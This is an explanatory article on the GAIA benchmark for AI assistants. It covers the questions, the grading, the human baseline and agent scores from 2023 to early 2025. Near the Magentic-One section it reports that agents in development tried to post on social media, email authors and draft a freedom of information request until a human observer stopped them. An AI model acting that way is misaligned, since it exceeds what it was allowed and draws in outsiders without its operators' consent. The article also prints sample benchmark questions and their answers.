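# GAIA: how AI assistants went from 15 to over 90 percent on multi-step questions that need tools and browsing

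## What GAIA asks, how it is graded, and the scores of 2023

GAIA is a benchmark, a fixed set of 466 questions for comparing AI systems. It tests how well an AI assistant can look things up and work things out. Each question has a single short answer, such as a number, a name or a brief list. Researchers at Meta, Hugging Face (a company that hosts AI models and datasets) and AutoGPT (an open-source software project) released it in November 2023. In *GAIA*, Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) reported that people scored 92 percent, while GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, scored about 15 percent even with web browsing and other add-ons. By June 2026, the top entry on Hugging Face's *GAIA Leaderboard* had reached 93.36 percent.

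Benchmark designers of the early 2020s mostly chose tasks that people find difficult. The best known of their tests, MMLU, is a multiple-choice exam of about 15,000 questions in 57 subjects, including law and the sciences. GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent on it, compared with 34.5 percent for people without special training and an estimated 89.8 percent for experts, which left little room for higher scores. Harder tasks, such as writing a good book or solving a problem that only a few mathematicians can solve, are difficult to grade because few people can judge the result and an AI judge needs to be stronger than the system it is judging.

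Mialon and colleagues instead collected tasks that are simple for a person to understand, tedious to carry out and easy to check. They compared the idea to "proof of work" in cryptography, where a computer must do a long calculation but anyone can quickly verify the result. An error at any step usually makes the final answer wrong, so a correct answer is decent evidence that every step was right. The researchers also claimed that artificial general intelligence depends on a system being as robust as an average person on questions like these.

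### Language models with tools

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a web page or run a calculation, and its information about the world comes from its training data. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model receives a question and a list of tools, then writes a request to use one of them, such as a search query. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. The model then generates its next action based on that result, and the loop repeats until it gives a final answer or reaches a limit.

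The scaffold is the software around the model, including its prompts, tools, memory and control loop. A simple example is the default setup for *GAIA* in Inspect Evals, a collection of AI tests from the British government. It gives the model a command line, Python and a web browser, allows one submitted answer, and stops after 100 messages. EvalScope, another testing package, provides only a command line inside an isolated container, where the model can download pages and read any attached file.

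GAIA leaves all of this to the entrant. Several earlier tests of tool use supplied a closed environment or a fixed set of programming interfaces, and Mialon and colleagues worried that a good score there might only show that a system had learned those particular interfaces. GAIA has the assistant use the real web instead. The drawback is that a GAIA score always reflects the model and the scaffold together. The assistant only has to search, click and read on the web, and never has to post a comment, upload a file or book anything.

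### One question from each level

The questions come in three levels of difficulty, and the paper opens with a sample of each. The Level 1 sample is about a medical study: how many people actually enrolled in a clinical trial on the bacterium *H. pylori* in acne patients, from January to May 2018, as listed on the website of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH)? The answer is 90. The person who wrote the question also wrote down how to get there:

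1. Search Google for "nih".
2. Open the first result, the NIH home page.
3. Type "h pylori acne" into the search box there.
4. Under "More", choose "Clinical Trials".
5. Open the result about *H. pylori* and acne.
6. Check that the dates are January to May 2018.
7. Switch to "Tabular View".
8. Scroll down to the actual enrollment and note the number.

This took eight minutes and one tool, a web browser. Each step is easy, but an assistant can fail at any of them, for instance by opening a different acne trial or by reporting the planned enrollment instead of the actual one. The sixth step is also less certain than it looks. A copy of the registry entry, *Prevalence of H.Pylori in Patients With Acne Vulgaris Acne Vulgaris*, confirms the 90 participants but says the study ran from March 2017 to March 2018. The record was last updated in May 2018. A person who has found the only plausible trial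 will ignore the mismatch, but a very literal assistant might keep searching for a trial that fits the dates.

In the Level 2 sample question, the assistant gets a picture of a pint of ice cream and must work out how many percent its butterfat content is above or below the US federal standard, as reported by Wikipedia in 2020, assuming the whole pint is ice cream. It has to get the fat content from the picture, find the right article as it stood in 2020, and calculate the difference. The federal minimum is 10 percent milk fat and the reference answer is +4.6, so the pint would contain 14.6 percent fat if the difference is in percentage points, or 10.46 percent if it is relative to the minimum. People seem to have agreed on one reading without much trouble.

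Level 3 questions take more steps, and each step depends on the one before. One example starts from NASA's Astronomy Picture of the Day for January 21, 2006, which shows two astronauts, one of them looking much smaller than the other. The assistant must find which member of the smaller-looking astronaut's astronaut group had spent the least time in space as of August 2023, and how many minutes that was, excluding members who never flew.

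The picture, NASA's *Apollo 12* (2006), shows Alan Bean on the Moon, with the photographer, Pete Conrad, reflected in Bean's helmet. The smaller astronaut is therefore Conrad, who joined NASA in 1962 as one of the nine astronauts in its second group. Another member, Elliot See, died before flying, which is why the question excludes astronauts who never flew in space. Of the other eight, Ed White spent the least time in space, at 4 days, 1 hour and 56 minutes, or 5,876 minutes. The reference answer is "White; 5876". An assistant that mistakes the small figure in the visor for Bean will look up the wrong astronaut group, and its remaining steps will not lead to the right answer.

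### Levels, counts and the two splits

Mialon and colleagues set the levels by the number of steps and tools that the question's author needed:

- Level 1 questions take no tools, or one tool and no more than five steps.
- Level 2 questions take roughly five to ten steps and a combination of tools.
- Level 3 questions may take any number of steps and any number of tools.

"GAIA: A Benchmark for General AI Assistants" calls these definitions loose. The acne question, for example, is in Level 1 despite having eight recorded steps. The first four only get the annotator to the trial registry, and someone who knew the registry's address could skip most of them. A question with fewer than ten steps can also be in Level 3 if the web navigation is complicated.

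GAIA has 146 questions at Level 1, 245 at Level 2 and 75 at Level 3. Level 2 therefore makes up more than half of the overall score. Level 3 makes up only 16 percent, so a system that failed every Level 3 question could still score 84 percent.

Web browsing is by far the most common requirement. In the conference version of *GAIA*, Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2024) counted 355 questions for which annotators browsed the web, 154 that involved code or a calculator, 138 that involved images, audio or video, and 129 that required reading files such as PDFs or spreadsheets. Many questions fall into several of these categories. About 110 files are attached to questions, most often Excel spreadsheets, followed by images and PDFs. The questions are all in English, and many rely on English-language web pages.

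The questions are also divided into two splits. The validation set is public, including the answers, so that developers can test their own systems. The test set has public questions but secret answers, so developers must submit their systems' answers to the official leaderboard to get a score. Mialon and colleagues report 166 validation questions and 300 test questions. The released validation set has 165, the same number that Princeton University's *GAIA Benchmark* uses for its own evaluations: 53 at Level 1, 86 at Level 2 and 26 at Level 3. A single Level 3 answer therefore changes the validation score for that level by almost four points.

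Models may pick up public answers in training, so Hugging Face's *GAIA dataset* is available only to people who agree not to repost it where web crawlers can reach it. Judging by the leaderboard, this has had limited success. Hugging Face has stopped accepting validation results there, saying they were "no longer informative", and now ranks systems on the test set alone.

### Quasi-exact match

A short program, rather than a person or an AI model, grades each answer by comparing it with the reference answer. The two must be identical after some simple tidying, a rule the GAIA team calls quasi-exact match. To make this workable, assistants receive a standard prompt with instructions to end with a marked final answer, keep it as short as possible, and leave out units, articles and abbreviations unless the question requires them.

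The program, which Hugging Face publishes, first checks whether the reference answer is a number. If it is, the program deletes dollar signs, percent signs and commas from the assistant's answer and checks whether what remains is the same number. For the acne question, "90" and "90%" would both pass, but "90 patients" would fail because the program cannot turn it into a number. The program also doesn't allow for rounding, so 4.59 is wrong if the reference answer is 4.6.

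If the reference answer is text, the program removes spaces and punctuation and ignores capital letters, so "Sea gull" matches "seagull". It still rejects "St. Petersburg" when the reference answer is "Saint Petersburg", although a human grader would accept it.

If the reference answer contains a comma or a semicolon, the program treats it as a list. It splits both answers at those marks, checks that they have the same number of pieces, and compares the pieces in order. One wrong or misplaced piece makes the whole answer wrong. This explains some stiff phrasing in the questions, such as requests to put colors in alphabetical order.

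In the 2023 paper, the astronaut question includes an instruction to write the minutes with a comma as the thousands separator. An assistant that follows this instruction will answer "White; 5,876". The grading program splits that into three pieces, "White", "5" and "876", and marks it wrong because the reference answer, "White; 5876", has only two. The conference version of the paper omits the instruction.

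When strict rules like these misgrade an answer, they usually mark a correct one wrong, which careful formatting can sometimes prevent. But the program checks only the final answer, so an assistant also gets full credit for a right answer reached by a lucky guess or faulty reasoning. Mialon and colleagues list this among GAIA's limitations. They chose not to grade the steps because different paths can lead to the same answer, and they saw no simple way to score them. Grading only the answer makes the process fast, free and consistent.

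### One attempt or many

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same system can answer a question correctly in one run and wrongly in another. Developers handle this variation differently when they report results, so their scores are not comparable.

The simplest measure is pass@1, the share of questions that a system gets right in a single attempt, often averaged over several complete runs. Pass@k is the share that it gets right at least once in k attempts, so the score can rise with k even though the system has not improved. If a system has probability p of answering a question correctly on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 30 percent, that chance is about 66 percent for three attempts (1 − 0.7³) and about 97 percent for ten.

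Since p is unknown in practice, testers run n attempts on each question, count the c correct ones, and estimate pass@k as 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n are all wrong. The score is the average of these estimates over all the questions.

Pass@k counts a question as solved if any of k attempts matches the benchmark's answer key. A user who gets ten different answers has no key to identify the right one, so pass@k is best read as an upper limit, the score a system would get if it could always tell which of its own attempts was correct.

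In consensus scoring, the system makes many attempts and only the most common answer is graded, so the answer key plays no part in choosing it. With 64 attempts, this is usually labeled cons@64. It works well when the wrong answers vary. If 20 of 64 attempts give the right city and the other 44 are spread thinly over a dozen wrong ones, the right city is chosen. If 25 of those 44 agree on the same wrong city, that city is chosen instead, and the consensus does worse than an attempt picked at random, which would be right 31 percent of the time. GAIA's short answers suit this kind of vote because they are easy to compare. Consensus is a legitimate way to build a system, but cons@64 takes 64 times as much computation as a single attempt.

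The leaderboard has a milder version of the same issue. Mialon and colleagues averaged over three runs in the paper where they could, but Hugging Face lists only the best run for each entry. The best of several runs tends to score somewhat above their average, and the leaderboard doesn't show how many runs each entry had.

### How people wrote and checked the questions

The researchers wrote the first questions themselves, then gave them as examples to paid annotators from Surge AI, a company that supplies human-written data, and asked for more. Unless it was a self-contained puzzle, each new question had to rely on an attached file or on a source likely to remain available, such as Wikipedia or a research paper. The answer had to be short, unambiguous and stable over time. It also could not already appear online in plain text, so that a model could not find or remember it without doing the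 work. Annotators had to choose questions that a person could answer in a reasonable time and that a useful assistant should be able to answer. The researchers later added a check that the websites needed for the questions allow automated visitors.

Two new annotators then independently tried to answer each of 623 draft questions. Mialon and colleagues report that both agreed with the question writer's answer on 55 percent of the drafts, only one did on 27 percent, and neither did on 18 percent.

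A disagreement can mean that the question is bad or that the checker made a mistake. A draft counted as valid if both checkers matched the author's answer, or if one did and the other had made a mistake. By this standard, 68 percent of the drafts were valid as written (75 percent at Level 1, 68 percent at Level 2 and 47 percent at Level 3). The team repaired the rest where it could and discarded the others. The main problem was ambiguity. A typical ambiguous question was about a web page that had changed over the years, so the answer depended on which version the reader opened. A small fix, such as adding a date, was often enough. The researchers estimated that each finished question took about two hours of annotators' time.

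More than half of the draft questions at Level 3, the hardest level, had flaws, even though their writers were trying to avoid mistakes. A question with more steps has more places where it can be ambiguous.

About 424 of the 623 drafts, or 68 percent, were fine from the start, but GAIA has 466 questions. The other 40 or so must be repaired drafts or questions from the researchers' own first batch.

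Having two people check each question is a good way to catch ambiguous questions. It works less well when the question writer and both checkers make the same error, such as misreading a page in the same way. Some errors did get through. Hugging Face's *GAIA-Verified* reports that 27 of the 165 validation questions are defective.

### What the human score measures

The 92 percent score for people comes from this checking process. It is the share of the checkers' answers to valid questions that were correct. The score was 93.9 percent at Level 1, 91.8 percent at Level 2 and 87.3 percent at Level 3.

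The human score of 92 percent is slightly odd because it covers only valid questions. A question counted as valid only if at least one of its two checkers got it right, so the score could not have fallen below 50 percent. Even a good question was excluded if both checkers got it wrong. The published percentages give nearly the same score. Out of every 100 drafts, 55 were valid questions that both checkers got right and 13 were valid ones that only one got right. That makes 123 correct answers out of 136, or about 90 percent. Across all drafts, including the invalid ones, the checkers matched the author's answer only about 68 percent of the time.

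People's accuracy on GAIA lies somewhere between 68 and 92 percent. The lower figure counts faulty questions as human errors, and the higher one leaves out the questions that gave people the most trouble. The true value is probably much nearer to 92, since most of the disagreements seem to have come from the questions. Nobody had a fresh group of people answer the final 466 questions, so a system that scores 93 percent on them has not beaten people in a like-for-like comparison.

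These people were also not a random sample. All were based in the United States, and the group that wrote and checked the questions was well educated: 61 percent reported a bachelor's degree, 26 percent a master's and 17 percent a doctorate. Mialon and colleagues call them non-experts, which is fair for questions about ice cream and astronauts, but "average human", the phrase in their claim about general intelligence, fits them less well.

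People were not fast. They needed 6.8 minutes on average for a Level 1 question, 10.5 for Level 2 and 17.7 for Level 3.

### The scores of 2023

Mialon and colleagues tested four AI setups. Two were language models without tools, GPT-4 and the newer GPT-4 Turbo. The third was AutoGPT, a full agent that runs GPT-4 in a loop and lets it choose its own tools. The fourth was GPT-4 on the ChatGPT website with plugins, add-ons that OpenAI offered at the time for tasks such as browsing and calculation. For comparison, they also typed the questions into a search engine and checked whether the first page of results gave the answer.

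The scores by level are theirs, in percent. The last column weights them by the number of questions at each level.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.1 | 2.6 | 0 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 13.0 | 5.5 | 0 | 7.0 |
| AutoGPT (with GPT-4) | 14.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 4.7 |
| GPT-4 with plugins | 30.3 | 9.7 | 0 | 14.6 |
| Search engine | 7.4 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 |
| People | 93.9 | 91.8 | 87.3 | 91.7 |

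The well-known 15 percent is the average score of GPT-4 with plugins across the three levels, weighted by the number of questions in each: (146 × 30.3 + 245 × 9.7 + 75 × 0) / 466 = 14.6. About two thirds of that score comes from Level 1. No AI system answered any Level 3 question correctly.

The score for GPT-4 with plugins is the hardest in the table to reproduce. ChatGPT's plugins were not available to other programs, so the researchers typed in the questions by hand. For each question, they made their best guess at what GPT-4 would need, and either switched on a mode that runs code and reads files or picked up to three plugins from other companies. Often they chose one plugin for opening links, one for browsing and one for computation. Plugins kept changing or vanishing from the store during the testing, and OpenAI withdrew its own browsing tool for a time because it could get around paywalls.

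Mialon and colleagues call GPT-4's 2023 score an "oracle" estimate because a person read each question and chose the tools for the model. The score estimates how GPT-4 might do if it were given the right tools every time. Choosing the tools is part of what GAIA is supposed to test, so the 15 percent overstates how well GPT-4 could do on its own.

No whole number of correct answers out of 146 gives 30.3 percent or the search engine's 7.4 percent, and none out of 245 gives 9.7 percent. AutoGPT's scores do fit, at 21 and 1 correct answers. So both baselines that people ran by hand seem to have been scored on slightly different sets of questions from the final one. The effect on the total is probably small, but 14.6 may not be exact to the decimal.

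AutoGPT is the better measure of a 2023 agent because it used the same model, GPT-4, without a person picking the tools. Its overall score was only half a point above that of GPT-4 with no tools. Mialon and colleagues call its results disappointing even compared with plain GPT-4 at Level 1, but their table shows AutoGPT ahead there, with 14.4 percent against 9.1. AutoGPT did worse at Level 2, where it got one question right out of 245 and plain GPT-4 averaged about six. It took 7.6 minutes per question on Level 1 and 11.7 on Level 2, longer than people took. The researchers suspected that the way AutoGPT prompted and configured GPT-4 was partly responsible for the poor results. If so, better scaffolds could raise scores without any change to the model.

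GPT-4 without tools answered some questions correctly, partly from memory. On some questions where annotators had used a browser, it had memorized the facts needed for the intermediate steps and only had to combine them. A low GAIA score from a model without tools therefore shows that most of the questions require tools, but not that any particular question does.

A question about moths shows how browsing could fill a gap in a model's knowledge. According to a 2010 paper by Nedoshivina, where did the Vietnamese specimens that Kuznetzov described eventually end up? The answer had to be just the city's name, spelled out. Without tools, GPT-4 replied that it could not browse the internet and did not answer. With browsing, it found the paper in one search, answered "Saint Petersburg" and got the point. The paper is a catalogue of moth specimens, and its title gives their location as the Zoological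 Institute in St. Petersburg. Having the answer in the title made the question easy, and seems to conflict with the rule that answers should not be on the web in plain text.

Browsing sometimes helped in a less trivial way. When asked for the color of the object James Bond hides under at the end of the film *Goldfinger*, GPT-4 first searched for the color of the "object". It found on a page about the ending that the object was a parachute, searched for the parachute's color, and correctly answered orange and white. Longer questions call for this kind of adjustment from one search to the next. The researchers could not repeat the result after OpenAI replaced that version of the browsing tool.

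Another question describes a standard Rubik's cube that has been taken apart into its 26 visible pieces, with one two-colored piece removed. The question lists which pieces have been found, and the assistant has to name the colors of the missing one. Only edge pieces have two colors, and a cube has 12 of them. All the blue pieces have been found, which rules out four edges. The orange center and its four neighbors have been found, which rules out three more. The pieces on the opposite face, which is red, have also been found, which rules out another three. Only green-white and green-yellow are left. The green pieces bordering yellow have been found, so the missing piece is green and white.

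GPT-4 set the problem up correctly, with red opposite orange. It went through the clues one by one and noted that the red pieces opposite the orange ones had been found, but then answered "Red, Yellow", a piece it had just ruled out in its notes. A browser could not have helped, since the question contained everything needed for the answer. Mialon and colleagues found that assistants often struggled with puzzles of this kind, many of which are Level 1 questions because they require no tools.

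## Hand-built agents of 2024

Mialon and colleagues suspected that AutoGPT's scaffold had held GPT-4 back, and the entries from early 2024 support this. Hugging Face's records for the validation set include seven entries that use GPT-4 Turbo. Without tools, the model answered 9.7 percent of the 165 questions correctly. Using the same model, an agent named FRIDAY reached 34.5 percent in January 2024, a team of agents from Microsoft reached 39.4 percent in March, and a system named AgentIM reached 40 percent in May.

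Tools and scaffolding therefore added about 30 points. This estimate is rough because OpenAI updated GPT-4 Turbo during those months and developers could tune their systems on the public answers. Scaffolding also didn't guarantee a high score. Warm-up Act, a February entry that used the same model, got only 17.6 percent.

By December 2024 the best score on the hidden test questions was about 65 percent. Most of the developers behind this rise built scaffolds around general models rather than training a model for the task.

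### What tools added to GPT-4 Turbo

*GPTSwarm* (2024) shows in more detail which tools mattered. In this framework, several copies of an agent answer the same question separately, and a language model picks the answer that most of them agree on. The researchers kept GPT-4 Turbo fixed, varied the tools and the number of copies on the 53 Level 1 validation questions, and averaged each score over five runs.

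| Setup | Level 1 score (%) | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, no tools | 16.6 | 13 |
| One agent, web search | 18.9 | 61 |
| One agent, file reading | 25.3 | 56 |
| One agent, web search and file reading | 25.7 | 71 |
| Three agents with both, voting | 28.3 | 181 |
| Seven agents with both, voting | 30.6 | 415 |

Reading files helped more than searching the web, which is odd because human annotators used a browser for three quarters of the benchmark's questions. This is probably because GPTSwarm's web access was poor. It could run a Google search or download from an address given in the question, but it could not click through a website. The reasoning method also changed a little between setups, and scores varied by about three points from run to run, so the difference between 25.3 and 25.7 is not meaningful. Going from one agent to seven added about five points and raised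 the time per question to nearly seven minutes, about as long as a person takes.

GPTSwarm's overall score of 18.45 percent is the plain average of its scores on the three levels, so the 26 questions at Level 3 together count as much as the 86 at Level 2. Its score is 21.3 percent when weighted by the number of questions, as the 9.7 percent for GPT-4 Turbo alone is.

### Magentic-One's orchestrator and specialists

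Microsoft's Magentic-One had much better web access. Fourney, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Magentic-One*, describe a team of five agents:

- The Orchestrator plans the work, gives the other agents instructions and decides when the task is finished.
- The WebSurfer controls a real browser. For each instruction it takes one action, such as clicking a link or summarizing a page, and returns a screenshot and a description of the result.
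- The FileSurfer opens PDFs, spreadsheets, images and audio files in a viewer that converts them to text.
- The Coder writes and debugs programs.
- The ComputerTerminal runs the programs. It contains no language model.

Fourney and colleagues compare the exchange between the Orchestrator and the WebSurfer to a telephone call with technical support. The Orchestrator has the plan but cannot act on the page, so it sends instructions to the WebSurfer and waits for a report of the result. Dividing the work also keeps each choice small, because the Orchestrator picks one of four specialists and the specialist picks from its own short list of actions.

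The Orchestrator keeps two written records, called ledgers. Before any agent acts, it fills in the task ledger, listing the facts given in the question, facts to look up, facts to work out, and educated guesses. The guesses let the model use uncertain information from memory without treating it as established. The Orchestrator then writes a step-by-step plan that assigns each step to a specialist, though the agents can depart from the plan.

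The second record, the progress ledger, holds the Orchestrator's answers to five questions, which it goes through before every step:

1. Is the task complete?
2. Is the team repeating itself?
3. Is it making progress?
4. Which agent should act next?
5. What instruction should that agent get?

If the team is repeating itself or not making progress, the Orchestrator adds one to a stall counter. It carries on while the count is one or two, so the team can recover from a small error. Once the count passes two, it stops and works out what probably went wrong and what it has learned. It then updates its facts and guesses and writes a new plan, and all the agents clear their working memory before starting on it. The work continues until the Orchestrator judges the task complete or the system reaches a limit on time or attempts. Either way, the system gives an answer, even if it has to guess. GAIA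 doesn't penalize wrong answers, so guessing can't lower the score.

Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, in *Magentic-One*, a shorter article with the same title, follow one GAIA question through the system. An attached image shows a Python script, which the assistant must run on a list of strings. The output is a web address with C++ source code. The assistant must compile and run that code too, then add up the third and fifth integers. Magentic-One takes six steps:

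1. The FileSurfer opens the image and extracts the script.
2. The Coder analyzes the script.
3. The ComputerTerminal runs it and gets the web address.
4. The WebSurfer opens the address and extracts the C++ code.
5. The Coder analyzes the C++ code.
6. The ComputerTerminal runs it.

The Orchestrator then marks the task complete and gives the result. If the FileSurfer had misread one character in the image, the script might have printed an address that doesn't exist, and the WebSurfer would have returned an error page. After a few failed attempts, the stall counter would pass two, and the new plan might send the FileSurfer back to the image. A system without this check could keep trying the same address until it ran out of time.

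### One system, two sets of models

The standard version of Magentic-One used GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024, for every agent that needed a model. It scored 32.3 percent on the test set. A second version used o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, for the Orchestrator's planning and the Coder's work. It scored 38 percent. On the validation set, the same change raised the score from 37.0 to 46.1 percent.

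Few comparisons from 2024 are this clean, since only the models changed. Across both sets, correct answers rose from 158 to 190 out of 465, or about seven percentage points, which is more than chance would usually produce. Fourney and colleagues think o1-preview helped because GAIA contains many logic puzzles. On AssistantBench, a test of web research with less puzzle-solving, changing the models raised accuracy only from 25.3 to 27.7 percent.

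Hugging Face's own agent improved far more when its model changed. In May 2024 it scored 17.0 percent on the validation set with Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta. Seven weeks later it scored 44.2 percent with GPT-4o, although the agent itself may also have changed.

A newer model did not always bring a higher score. Microsoft's March system answered 65 validation questions correctly with GPT-4 Turbo, four more than Magentic-One did with GPT-4o in October. The difference is small enough to be noise. Magentic-One also had to handle two other benchmarks with the same agents, which may have lowered its GAIA score by a few points.

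Its 38 percent on the test set was 2.5 points below the leader's score. With 300 questions, the margin of error is about 5.5 points either way, so the top five systems of October 2024 were effectively tied.

### Removing the parts of Magentic-One

Fourney and colleagues also reran the GPT-4o version on the validation set with parts removed or simplified. Performance fell by 31 percent when they replaced the Orchestrator with a basic version that only chose which agent should act next, with no ledgers, plan or stall counter. It fell by 39 percent without the FileSurfer and by 21 percent without the agents for code.

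These drops must be percentages of the original score rather than percentage points, because the full system scored only 37 percent. If it started from 61 correct answers, as in its leaderboard entry, it would have answered about 42 questions correctly with the basic orchestrator, 37 without the FileSurfer and 48 without code.

The remaining agents sometimes compensated for a missing one. When no agent could run code, the FileSurfer read a program and predicted its output. The others searched online for a PDF viewer when the FileSurfer was missing.

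In the Orchestrator test, the researchers removed planning, progress tracking and detailed instructions all at once, so the results can't show which of them mattered. They also didn't test a single agent with all the same tools. They believe the multi-agent design was a main reason for the system's performance, but leave that comparison to future work.

They also suggest that the design's overhead is worthwhile on long tasks and a hindrance on short ones, but the GAIA scores show the opposite pattern. The version with o1-preview scored slightly higher than Omne, the leader at the time, at Level 1 (54.8 percent to 53.8) but lower at Level 2 (32.7 to 37.1) and Level 3 (22.9 to 26.5).

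The researchers had GPT-4o analyze what went wrong in each run on the validation questions of all three benchmarks and sort the causes into categories. The most common problem was persisting with something that had already failed, such as repeating a search without changing the words. The second most common was accepting a result without checking it. The stall counter is meant to catch the first problem, but it depends on the Orchestrator detecting that the team is stuck, and it evidently missed many cases.

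The tools also missed information that some GAIA questions require. The WebSurfer could not watch videos. The FileSurfer lost figures and page layout when it converted files to text, and its audio transcripts left out music and other sounds.

Magentic-One was also slow and expensive, perhaps taking tens of minutes and costing several dollars per task. *Affordable AI Assistants with Knowledge Graph of Thoughts* (2025) compares the costs of several agents on the validation set but leaves Magentic-One off its chart because the high cost would have distorted the scale.

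Some of the agents' workarounds were more worrying than searching for a PDF viewer. During development, they occasionally tried to recruit people to help them, which a GAIA score does not measure. They attempted to post on social media and email textbook authors, and once drafted a freedom of information request to a government body. These attempts failed because the agents lacked the necessary accounts or tools, or because a human observer stopped them.

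### Omne's router

Omne led the test leaderboard in October 2024 with 40.5 percent. According to *Long Term Memory* (2024), it used the same two models as Magentic-One, GPT-4o and o1-preview, and was also built on AutoGen, Microsoft's toolkit for multi-agent systems (no relation to AutoGPT).

Omne first uses a router, which runs on o1-preview, to classify each question by whether it needs anything from the web. If it doesn't, the question goes to a "logic expert", also built with o1-preview, along with a file reader if there is an attachment. Every other question goes to a group of GPT-4o agents with four tools: a web browser, Bing search, the file reader and the logic expert.

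The Rubik's cube puzzle that GPT-4 got wrong in 2023 would presumably take the direct route, which involves no web search that could waste time or mislead the model.

On the validation set, Omne and Magentic-One with o1-preview each got 76 of 165 questions right. On the test set, Omne got 122 right and Magentic-One got 114. The two systems organize the same models in quite different ways but got almost the same results.

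The paper is mainly about long-term memory, and its abstract presents the GAIA result as evidence for the approach. But its description of the GAIA setup doesn't mention stored memories, and it attributes the Level 3 score of 13 out of 49 to strong base models. It reports no run without the router or the logic expert, so the contribution of each is unknown.

### From 40 to 65 percent

Google's Langfun agent came next, with 49.3 percent on the test set, according to a comparison table in *Eliza* (Gao, Walters and colleagues, 2025). Langfun was not among the leaders on October 21, 2024, and a competitor described its score as recent on December 23, so the result probably dates from the weeks between. Nearly all of its lead over Omne came from Level 2, where it answered 82 questions correctly and Omne answered 59. At Level 3 it got 12 right, one fewer than Omne.

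The competitor was H2O.ai, a software company, which announced a score of 65 percent that same day. *H2O.ai Tops GAIA Leaderboard* (McKinney, 2024) describes a single agent that, unlike Magentic-One, had no orchestrator and very little scaffolding. It worked mainly by writing and running code, and it could call tools such as web search, audio transcription and o1. It used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as its main model and chose its final answer by majority vote over three attempts.

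McKinney defends the simple design by citing a warning from Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, that developers can spend six months building a scaffold only for the next model to do the same thing without it. H2O.ai's result shows that a high score didn't require a team of specialists, but not that a simple scaffold is better, because the agent also had a different main model, different tools and three attempts per question. Answering that question requires controlled tests, such as those in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which run the same models in different scaffolds.

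The 65 percent is a score on the test set. McKinney compares it with other systems' test results, and a later company announcement, *H2O.ai Tops the General AI Assistant Test*, confirms that H2O.ai reports test-set scores. Another figure given for the agent, 63.64 percent, is almost certainly a validation score, because it equals 105 correct answers to the 165 validation questions, and no whole number of correct answers out of 300 or 301 test questions gives the same percentage.

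Most hand-built agents in 2024 used off-the-shelf models without further training. The main exception came from Trase, a company that builds AI agents for businesses. Its agent first led the test leaderboard in September 2024 with a score of 35.55 percent, which Red Cell Partners' *Trase Tops GAIA Leaderboard* credits partly to fine-tuning (further training) the base model.

Trase's better-known scores, 66.78 percent on the test set and 70.3 percent on validation, are from 2025, probably early in the year. Red Cell Partners' *Trase Tops Hugging Face Leaderboard Again* is undated, but it mentions OpenAI's deep research, which came out in February 2025. It also calls 66.78 percent the highest published test score, which H2O.ai later beat with 75 percent. Trase says computing costs roughly $10 per question and attributes the improvement partly to fixing failures from earlier tests, including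 some caused by network errors.

All scores are in percent, and a dash marks a level score that the developer's announcement does not give.

| Date | System | Split | Overall | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2024 | GPTSwarm | Validation | 18.45 (21.3 weighted) | 30.56 | 20.93 | 3.85 |
| Sep 2024 | Trase, first lead | Test | 35.55 | – | – | – |
| Oct 2024 | Magentic-One, GPT-4o | Test | 32.33 | 46.24 | 28.30 | 18.75 |
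| Oct 2024 | Magentic-One, GPT-4o | Validation | 36.97 | 54.72 | 33.72 | 11.54 |
| Oct 2024 | Magentic-One, with o1-preview | Test | 38.00 | 54.84 | 32.70 | 22.92 |
| Oct 2024 | Magentic-One, with o1-preview | Validation | 46.06 | 56.60 | 46.51 | 23.08 |
| Oct 2024 | Omne | Test | 40.53 | 53.76 | 37.11 | 26.53 |
| Oct 2024 | Omne | Validation | 46.06 | 60.38 | 44.19 | 23.08 |
| Oct–Dec 2024 | Langfun | Test | 49.33 | 58.06 | 51.57 | 25.00 |
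| Dec 2024 | H2O.ai | Test | 65 | – | – | – |
| About Dec 2024 | H2O.ai | Validation | 63.64 | – | – | – |
| Early 2025 | Trase | Test | 66.78 | – | – | – |
| Early 2025 | Trase | Validation | 70.3 | – | – | – |

Most systems scored higher on the validation set than on the test set. The gap was about five points for Magentic-One with GPT-4o and eight with o1-preview. For FRIDAY it was ten (34.5 against 24.3 percent), and for Hugging Face's agent with GPT-4o it was eleven (44.2 against 33.3). The mix of difficulty levels can't explain the gap, because it is nearly the same in both sets.

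Tuning on the public questions probably explains part of the gap. Fourney and colleagues saw a similar effect on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on imitation websites. They used only one part of the benchmark while setting up their system, Magentic-One, which then completed 35.1 percent of the tasks in that part and 30.5 percent of the rest. They took the difference as a sign of mild overfitting. H2O.ai's agent is the only one in the table that scored higher on the test set, and the difference is slight.

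## Deep research systems of early 2025

Most leading agents of 2024 were scaffolds around models not trained specifically to browse. OpenAI did train a model to browse for deep research, a ChatGPT feature released on February 2, 2025, which searches the web for 5 to 30 minutes and then writes a report with citations. Two days later Hugging Face published an open imitation, and in March the Chinese startup Monica launched an agent named Manus. All three developers announced GAIA scores on the 165 validation questions, whose answers are public. OpenAI and Monica did not say which questions they had used, and competitors soon objected.

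### Training a model to browse

OpenAI's deep research runs on a version of o3, the then-unreleased successor to o1, according to *Introducing deep research* (2025). The *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes the model as an early version of o3, optimized for web browsing, that can also read a user's files and analyze data by writing and running Python.

OpenAI trained this model with end-to-end reinforcement learning on hard browsing and reasoning tasks. It gave few details, but the general method works like this:

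1. The model receives a task and some tools, here a browser and Python.
2. It searches, opens pages and runs calculations until it gives an answer.
3. A grader scores the result, for example by comparing the answer with a known one.
4. The training software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Choices from high-scoring attempts become more likely, and choices from low-scoring attempts become less likely.
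5. The cycle repeats over a great many attempts.

"End to end" means that the score for the outcome affects every choice, from the first search query to the wording of the answer, so nobody has to write down what a good search looks like. But one score covers dozens of actions, so a good search in a failed attempt counts as a bad one. Over enough attempts this mostly averages out, because good searches appear more often in attempts that succeed.

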